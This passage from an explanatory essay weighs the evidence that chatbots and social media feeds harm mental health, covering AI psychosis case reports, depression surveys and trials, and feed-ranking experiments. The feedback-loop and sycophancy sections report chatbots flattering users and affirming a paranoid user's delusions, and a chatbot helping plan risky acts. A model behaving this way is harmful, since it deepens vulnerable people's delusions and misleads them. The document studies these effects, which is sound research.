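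Cases collected in this way can't show strength, however many there are. A risk ratio requires four numbers: how many chatbot users fell ill and how many did not, and the same two numbers for people who don't use chatbots. News reports supply only part of the first. Suppose that one person in 5,000 has a first episode of psychosis each year, regardless of chatbot use. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million. About 140,000 of them would then have a first episode each year by coincidence, and many would leave chat logs that contain their delusions. Thirty-six cases could therefore occur whether chatbots raise the risk of psychosis, lower it or have no effect.

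In an article that Stuff republished, members of the review team compare the situation with thalidomide, where reports of individual babies came before the epidemiology. This precedent is a good reason to investigate. However, the limb defects that thalidomide caused were otherwise so rare that even a small cluster was far more than expected, as with scrotal cancer in Pott's chimney sweeps. Suicide and psychosis are common enough that some cases are inevitable among hundreds of millions of chatbot users.

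OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Unlike case reports, this estimate has a denominator. Among 700 million users, it would be about 490,000 people. OpenAI warned that the estimate could change materially and that its detection methods produce false positives, which matter a great deal when a condition is rare. If the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false positives would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points.

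Even an accurate figure would only be a prevalence, the share of users who have a condition at a given time. Detecting an effect would require a comparison with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's figure includes none of them. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares relying on such data to studying the effects of smoking using only people who buy cigarettes. People who are already becoming unwell may also use chatbots more, which would raise the prevalence among users even if chatbots had no effect. The 0.07% also isn't directly comparable with rates of psychosis in the general population, because those usually come from interviews or medical records and cover a year or a lifetime, whereas OpenAI counted what people typed in one week.

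Hospital records also can't show whether chatbot users are at greater risk than non-users. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the records of 215,712 patients receiving mental health care and classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having AI psychosis. Another 28 had psychotic ideas about AI. Danish researchers found 126 psychiatric patients whose notes mentioned chatbots, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. They judged that 38 of these patients might have been harmed, most often through worsened delusions (11 patients). Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the number of notes describing possible harm rose over time, but that would happen even if chatbots harmed nobody, as more people used them and more staff asked about them. These counts suggest that recognised cases are a tiny fraction of psychiatric patients, but they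 are probably too low because clinicians record chatbot use only if somebody brings it up.

### Depression in surveys and follow-up studies

The evidence on depression is better because surveys can include people who don't use AI. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 20,847 people surveyed in April and May 2025, of whom 10.3% used AI at least daily. After adjustment for age, gender, income, education and other social characteristics, daily users scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used AI on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The odds of at least moderate depression (a score of 10 or more) were 1.29 times as high with daily use (confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

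By Hill's criterion of strength, this association is weak. About a quarter of the participants had at least moderate depression, and when an outcome is that common, the odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio. Here the risk ratio is only about 1.2, which gives an E-value of 1.7. The largest odds ratio in any age group was 1.54, among people aged 45 to 64, and it gives an E-value of only about 2.5 even if it is treated as a risk ratio. An earlier psychiatric illness could easily be a confounder of that size, and Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not exclude it. The odds ratio was 1.32 at ages 25 to 44, and there was no significant association in the youngest group, aged 18 to 24. But only 214 people in that group used AI daily, too few to rule out a modest association.

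There was no clear dose-response at the top of the range. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points above non-users, slightly less than the 1.08 for once-a-day users, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. Purpose seemed to matter more, as personal use was associated with higher depression scores while use for work or school was not. The survey helped to rule out social media use as a confounder, since frequent AI users were no more likely than others to be frequent social media users, and adjusting for social media use left the association unchanged. Because everyone answered only once, the survey cannot show whether AI use or depression came first. Perlis and colleagues say their results are "equally consistent" with depression leading people to use AI.

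Other surveys do not clearly repeat the finding. *Beyond Frequency* found almost no association between how often Chinese university students used generative AI and their depressive symptoms. Students who used it for companionship had slightly more symptoms, but so did those who used it for programming or help with writing. Those who used it to search for information or translate had slightly fewer. The results also differ on whether using AI for work is associated with depression, so they give little support to Hill's viewpoint of consistency. Differences between students and American adults may explain the conflicting results.

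Perlis's group then addressed timing with a target trial emulation, a way of analysing observational data to imitate a randomised trial. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), they started with 19,099 adults surveyed in mid-2024 and defined the treatment as using AI several times a week or more. They weighted the participants so that the 2,862 frequent users resembled everyone else on the characteristics they had measured, of which there were 41 according to Perlis's slides, *AI, medical publishing, trust, and safety*. Random assignment would also have balanced the characteristics they had not measured. They then compared how depression scores had changed by a follow-up survey between October 2024 and January 2025.

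Frequent users' scores ended up 0.18 points lower relative to the others, with a confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. The interval excludes an increase as large as the difference in the one-time survey, although that survey compared daily users with people who never used AI. The emulation paper concludes that the earlier association "may have arisen from confounding", as quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*. This result is the best evidence so far that ordinary AI use does not make the average adult noticeably more depressed within a few months.

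Only 3,109 of the study's 19,099 participants (16.3%) returned for the follow-up, which weakens its evidence. The researchers gave more weight to returners who resembled the dropouts, but this can't correct for differences they didn't measure. Many of the frequent users had presumably been using AI for some time, and a study of later changes would miss any harm already done. The study was also too small to detect rare harms. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, about 470 of them remained, and a severe reaction in one user per thousand would on average have affected fewer than one of them. The researchers found no subgroups with different effects, but with so few people they could only have detected large or common differences. Perlis wrote in a set of slides that "Anecdote is not epidemiology", which is a sound objection to relying on news stories, but this study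 can't rule out the harms those stories describe.

The longest follow-up concerns people who use chatbots for company. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being later, after adjusting for well-being at the start and use at the follow-up. They did find an indirect association, in which heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy use at the follow-up was associated with less time spent with other people and lower well-being. But the follow-up survey measured use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so the results would look the same if unhappy or isolated people had turned to the chatbot during the year. The subtitle says that sustained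 companionship "predicts" lower well-being "through" lower human interaction, which implies an order of events that the two surveys cannot establish. The study also had no comparison group of people who had never used a companion chatbot.

### Starting an illness or making it worse

The case for plausibility is stronger than the case for strength or timing. Dohnány and colleagues propose a feedback loop between an agreeable chatbot and a vulnerable user. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training can make a chatbot sycophantic. Suppose a user suspects that his coworkers are plotting against him. The chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable, and he takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider. He states the suspicion with more certainty in his next message, and because the chatbot bases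 each reply on the conversation so far, it affirms the suspicion more strongly. If he also withdraws from friends, he loses the people most likely to disagree with him. Dohnány and colleagues compare the result to *folie à deux*, a condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion.

They tested part of this with 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. That supports the claim that a chatbot will adapt to a paranoid user. It is much weaker evidence about people, since the "user" was a language model told to act paranoid. The researchers also describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative. The first episode of Pierre's patient fits the loop well, but in her second she became delusional even though the chatbot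 gave her little encouragement.

Many clinicians suspect that chatbots more often worsen an illness than start one. The Harvard psychiatrist John Torous, who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but none came. In the *Harvard Gazette* interview *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, he distinguishes four roles a chatbot may play. It may be a catalyst that triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, amplify an existing illness, act as a "co-author" that helps a user develop a risky plan, or simply be the object of a delusion, as radio and television have been. Torous thinks the catalyst role is very rare and the others are more common. He says that someone developing schizophrenia whose delusions concern a chatbot would probably develop the illness without one.

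The absence of a wave of psychosis cases bears on coherence. If chatbots were a major cause of psychosis, clinics should have become busier as hundreds of millions of people started using them. But if chatbots added only 2% to the number of first episodes, no individual psychiatrist would notice. A chatbot that worsens an illness it didn't start can also be one of several causes of harm. If it turns a manageable illness into a hospital admission, then removing it would have prevented the admission, which was Hill's decisive question. The distinction between starting an illness and worsening it mainly affects whom researchers should compare. As with vulnerable teenagers on social media, a test of worsening would compare heavy users with equally ill people who use chatbots little, which the Danish records don't allow.

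### An exposure that changes with its user

Hill's examples were exposures such as tobacco smoke and nickel dust, which change little from year to year. Parikh and colleagues argue that AI differs from these in ways that make it hard to study, and illustrate this with a proposed study of adolescents. It would follow 13- to 17-year-olds never diagnosed with depression and measure their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and phone logs. The outcome would be a new depressive episode. The researchers would adjust for mental health at the start, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. This design would clearly improve on the existing surveys, particularly on timing. Parikh and colleagues do not discuss Hill, but each difficulty they raise weakens at least one of his viewpoints.

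First, the product changes between measurements. In OpenAI's tests on difficult mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 27% of the time by the company's own standards, and the October version, also called GPT-5, did so 92% of the time. A teenager in the proposed study might use several such versions within the year. This mainly weakens consistency. If one study finds harm and another does not, the first may have been wrong, or the product may have improved in between. Even when studies agree, their findings may not apply to the next version. But Parikh and colleagues point out that when a company changes its safety filters for everyone on a known date, it creates a natural experiment, an outside event that changes people's exposure regardless of their mood.

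Personalisation makes the criteria of strength and temporality harder to apply. Two teenagers who each spend an hour a day with the same chatbot may have different conversations, one about algebra and the other about wanting to die. An average over both could hide a strong effect on the second teenager. Temporality is less informative because a chatbot, unlike a cigarette, responds to its user's state of mind. If a girl's mood starts to slip in March, her conversations may be darker in April, and a diagnosis in May would follow those conversations without necessarily resulting from them. Phone logs that record only time spent would show none of this. Researchers would need the conversations and frequent measurements of mood, which are difficult to collect from children for good privacy reasons.

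The effects of chatbots may also vary with the amount of use, and Parikh and colleagues expect that moderate use may help people while extreme use harms them. Suppose that 10% of teenagers who never use a chatbot become depressed during the year, compared with 8% of light users and 14% of heavy users. If two-thirds of users are light users, 10% of all users become depressed, so comparing users with non-users gives a risk ratio of 1, even though the ratio for heavy users is 1.4. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, a survey of 952 people, found that people who had used generative AI scored about the same on a measure of distressing psychosis-like experiences as people who never had (13.9 against 13.1). But those who used it several times a day scored 21.8, compared with 12.7 for less frequent users. The survey can't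 establish whether heavy use caused the distress, but a yes-or-no question about AI use would have missed the association. Dose-response is much less useful as a criterion if effects follow this pattern, because a real effect might not produce a steady rise in risk.

Finally, people who never use AI are still exposed to it. Parikh and colleagues call this ambient exposure, by analogy with air pollution, and contrast it with the personal exposure of someone who chooses to use a chatbot. A boy in the comparison group may see a feed arranged by recommender algorithms and have friends who discuss their troubles, or his, with a chatbot. The proposed study would adjust for his social media use but still count him as unexposed. If his friends' chatbot use harms him too, the difference between the groups shrinks, and the study will underestimate the effect. If everyone had the same ambient exposure,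 researchers couldn't detect its effects by comparing individuals and would have to compare whole schools, countries or periods. Statisticians call it interference when one person's exposure affects another person's outcome, and randomly assigning chatbots to individuals does not remove it.

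## Experiments on feeds and chatbots, and what they add

The surveys can't rule out that unhappiness leads people to use platforms and chatbots, or that a third factor causes both the unhappiness and the use. Random assignment removes both explanations. If a lottery decides who gives up Facebook, the choice can't depend on a person's earlier mood, income, family life or any unmeasured trait. The groups will still differ a little by chance, but these differences tend to shrink as the sample grows, and the confidence interval allows for them. People can still bias the results by dropping out, or by answering differently because they know which group they are in.

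Hill's eighth viewpoint differs from a randomized experiment in two ways. First, Hill did not require random assignment. If a factory clears its dust and hires younger men in the same year, either change could explain a fall in illness. Similarly, Lembke's patients gave up social media when they felt at their worst, so they might have improved anyway. Second, the viewpoint is mainly about whether harm becomes rarer when someone removes an exposure. An experimenter can also introduce an exposure to people who did not have it before, and introducing a feed may not have the opposite effect of removing one.

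### Removing Facebook and introducing it

The largest experiment on giving up social media ran in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Everyone therefore knew they were in a study about deactivation, which made it less likely that one group would report feeling better just because the researchers seemed to expect it. However, the design measures only the effect of the extra five weeks, so it would miss any lasting benefit from the first week off, which both groups would have received.

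Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Staying off Facebook improved a combined index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy produce an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations. Chance is unlikely to explain the Facebook result. The Instagram result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, after they corrected for testing 61 outcomes.

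Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group. This agrees with the surveys in which girls fare worse than boys. But Allcott and colleagues had not planned the comparison, and differences this large between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062). Nobody under 18 took part, so the trial doesn't directly test the claims about younger teenagers. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the trial.

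The researchers also analysed the same participants as if there had been no experiment, by comparing heavier with lighter users and by following individuals over time. Both methods gave wrong answers, sometimes with the wrong sign, and the direction of the error was unpredictable. This weakens the surveys more than a general warning about confounding would, because it concerns the same people, platforms and questions. Because the direction of the error is unpredictable, researchers also can't correct a survey simply by assuming that it exaggerates the harm.

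Facebook's arrival offers a natural experiment in the other direction. The site opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used the staggered dates to estimate its effect on students' mental health. A student's mood did not determine when the site reached the college, which makes reverse causation unlikely. However, the dates were not assigned at random, so the estimate relies on the assumption that mental health would otherwise have changed in the same way at early and late colleges. Allcott and colleagues report that mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations. If 15% of students had previously met the criteria for anxiety or depression, and scores followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise the figure to about 17%.

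That is about 40% larger than the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020. The students were younger than most of the 2020 participants, and whole campuses joined at about the same time, so the two estimates need not conflict. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm mental health, but it doesn't show that recommender algorithms cause harm, because Facebook did not yet have a news feed.

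### Changing what people see

To learn about algorithms, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change only what it shows them. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on gun control or the minimum wage. In three of them, each person watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Some participants got three recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just seen, while the others got two. People watched for an average of 23 minutes.

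The slanted recommendations raised the share of like-minded videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, but nearly all the effects on opinions were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions, both in the third experiment, were small shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues chose the videos themselves, and a sequence that grew more extreme had no more effect on opinions than one that did not.

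The results may be weak partly because the treatment was weak. With at most four choices per person, a difference of 12 percentage points is about half a video. The recommendations also did not draw on anyone's viewing history. Still, the experiments were sensitive enough to detect some persuasion. Moderates who began with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one.

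*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) reports an experiment on the real X feeds of 1,256 Americans, who installed a browser extension during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified political posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, in both cases for a week. Each group had its own randomly assigned controls, whose feeds stayed as they were.

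Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of change in American public feeling. The directions of the shifts fit a dose-response relationship, but their sizes do not clearly fit one, because they were similar even though one group's exposure fell by 91% and the other's rose by only 23%. The intervals are wide, so this mismatch may be due to chance. Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4 while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no such effect in the survey afterwards.

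The half of the experiment that moved posts down kept the available posts and changed their order, so it comes close to the fair test that the platforms' lawyers asked about. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so expectations probably don't explain the result. The experiment shows that ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents, but everyone in the control groups was using X's algorithm, so it doesn't show that X's own ranking had made people more hostile than they would have been without it.

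### Switching an algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking. In 2023 users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Of the 4,965 Americans who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other for seven weeks, so some people switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. The table compares the people who switched with those who began on the same feed and kept it.

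| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Index of political attitudes (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Holds a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |

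The effects of switching on are all statistically significant, unlike those of switching off. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12. The p-value for switching off implies an interval from roughly −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes a fall that large, so a lack of data can't explain the difference. Neither switch had a detectable effect on well-being, party allegiance or hostility between parties.

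Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and people who had switched it on were more likely to start following such accounts. The chronological feeds of these users would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore still sees posts from many of the accounts it led them to follow. This may also explain why an earlier experiment, which replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 election, found no effect on political attitudes.

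This explanation has a gap because the lottery decided only who switched, and people had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who preferred the chronological feed were slightly older and more often had a degree. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also respond to it differently. The contrast between the table's columns is therefore partly observational, even though each column reports an experimental result.

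Whether a move to the right counts as harm is a political question, but the same pattern could occur with an eating disorder or compulsive use. An investigator who relied on Hill's eighth viewpoint would have switched the algorithm off, seen no change and concluded that the case for causation was somewhat weaker. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the language app Duolingo. If researchers stopped long-time users from practising for a week, nearly all of them would keep their French, and it would be absurd to infer that the app had taught them nothing. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

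Hill's decisive question is broader than the removal test because it also covers preventing exposure. The nickel refiners who started work after 1923 and escaped cancer of the nose show the benefit of never being exposed, which may be much greater than the benefit of stopping. Never joining a platform could likewise benefit a child much more than quitting one, but the deactivation trials provide little evidence about children who have not yet joined.

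### What the ChatGPT trial randomised

Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants sent and received over 300,000 messages, about 11 each per day, so most of them used the chatbot moderately.

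The researchers randomly assigned each participant a form of chatbot (text or one of two voices) and a kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Differences between those groups can therefore support causal conclusions, for example about whether a voice makes people more dependent than text does. But every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial could not measure whether using a chatbot for four weeks is better or worse than not using one.

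Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use either. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it and to socialise less, whatever version they had. Because participants chose their own dose, this is not randomised evidence of a dose-response relationship. As with the Character.AI users, loneliness during the study could have led to heavier use. The apparent advantage of voice over text faded among heavy users, but this is also hard to interpret because people chose how much to talk. To test dose, researchers would have to assign some people to ten minutes a day and others to an hour, and compare the groups as assigned, including those who ignored the instruction.

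### Compared with what?

The missing group matters because the effect of a chatbot depends on what people would otherwise have been doing. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the researcher Ben Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities did not reduce it. The chatbot therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube but no better than a stranger, and the experiment did not test time spent with a friend.

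Suppose that an hour with a chatbot makes people 4 points less lonely than an hour of videos would, and 10 points lonelier than an hour with friends would. If four-fifths of chatbot time replaces videos and the rest replaces time with friends, the chatbot reduces loneliness by 1.2 points on average. If only three-fifths replaces videos, it increases loneliness by 1.6 points. The average effect changes from a benefit to a harm even though the chatbot and its users' reactions to it stay the same.

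Tappin applies the point to an experiment on sycophancy, in which people discussed a real quarrel with either an agreeable chatbot or a less agreeable one. Those with the agreeable chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. In one version, however, the researchers had told the less agreeable chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as wrong. The result can help a company decide how its chatbot should behave, but it doesn't show that the agreeable chatbot was worse than a sympathetic spouse, who might have been just as agreeable. Trials can also overstate a chatbot's benefits. Symptoms improved more over four weeks in people who used Therabot, a chatbot designed for mental health treatment, than in people on a waiting list, but being told to wait for treatment may itself make people feel worse.

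The deactivation trial by Allcott and colleagues also has a comparison problem, because it mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that leaving Facebook cut their use of it by 37 minutes a day but their total time on apps by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram produced no detectable fall in total time. If the other apps are equally bad for people, the small effects are compatible with a larger harm from social media as a whole.

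Tappin sensibly recommends finding out what chatbots replace before designing the trials. The answer will change as chatbots spread, because the friends people would otherwise have called may be less available if they are using chatbots too.

### Whether experiments outrank observation

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that researchers give randomised trials too much weight in disputes about social media. A trial studies individuals for a few weeks, while much of the concern is about effects on whole societies over many years. They point out that a two-week trial of quitting smoking would find mainly irritability and weight gain. Short trials can therefore get even the direction of a long-run effect wrong.

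Their other main objection is interference. In a hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, 10% would be depressed if the platform did not exist. A pupil's own use adds 2 percentage points to the risk. Schoolmates' use adds up to 6 more points, in proportion to how many of them use it, because it leads to bullying and leaves fewer people to meet after school. Every pupil uses the platform until researchers pay 50 of them, chosen at random, to leave.

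| Situation | Added by own use | Added by schoolmates' use | Risk of depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the platform | 2 | 6 | 18% |
| Trial: pupils who stay | 2 | 5.7 | 17.7% |
| Trial: pupils who leave | 0 | 5.7 | 15.7% |
| Nobody uses the platform | 0 | 0 | 10% |

The trial finds a difference of 2 points, which correctly estimates what one pupil gains by leaving the platform while the others stay. Closing the platform to everyone would lower the risk by 8 points. If a pupil's own use added nothing to the risk, the trial would on average find no effect, even though the platform still accounted for a third or more of the depression in the school. Interference can also hide benefits, for instance if pupils who leave still hear useful news from those who stay.

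This is a strong argument against reading a small effect in a trial as a small effect on society. It does much less to restore confidence in the surveys, because surveys of individuals have the same limitation and are also subject to confounding. Trials of individuals can still provide evidence of lasting effects. The best evidence of hysteresis in a feed comes from Gauthier and colleagues, who assigned individuals for seven weeks.

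Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose combining trials with natural experiments, observational studies and theoretical models, for the same reason that Hill valued agreement between different kinds of study. They also want researchers to test particular designs, such as a ranking rule, instead of asking whether the world would be better without social media.

Liu and colleagues put more weight on null results. They accept that their experiments can't exclude effects that take years or that occur in a small, susceptible group. But slanted recommendations barely moved opinions in four experiments, which they find hard to reconcile with popular accounts of YouTube radicalising people on a massive scale. They take the absence of consistent short-term effects to suggest that radicalisation by algorithm "is not everywhere". On this view, the burden of proof now lies with those who claim that YouTube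 radicalises people on that scale.

How far the burden shifts depends on what the claim predicts. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that slanted recommendations change opinions within half an hour. Liu and colleagues aimed for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. An experiment with that chance will miss the effect 20% of the time if it exists, and will correctly find nothing 95% of the time if it doesn't. A null result then lowers the probability of the effect from 50% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%. Now suppose the claim is that recommendations change opinions only over several years. A 23-minute experiment would find nothing about 95% of the time whether the claim is true or false, so a null result should leave the probability at 50%.

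People who believe in slow or network-wide harms can therefore reasonably discount many of the null results, but they then need to say what evidence would count against their view. The obvious test is to randomise whole groups, such as schools, and follow them for a year or more. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no trial that had assigned participants' friends and families along with them. Research on Facebook's spread across campuses comes closest. It did find harm, but from a version of the site that had little in common with a modern feed.
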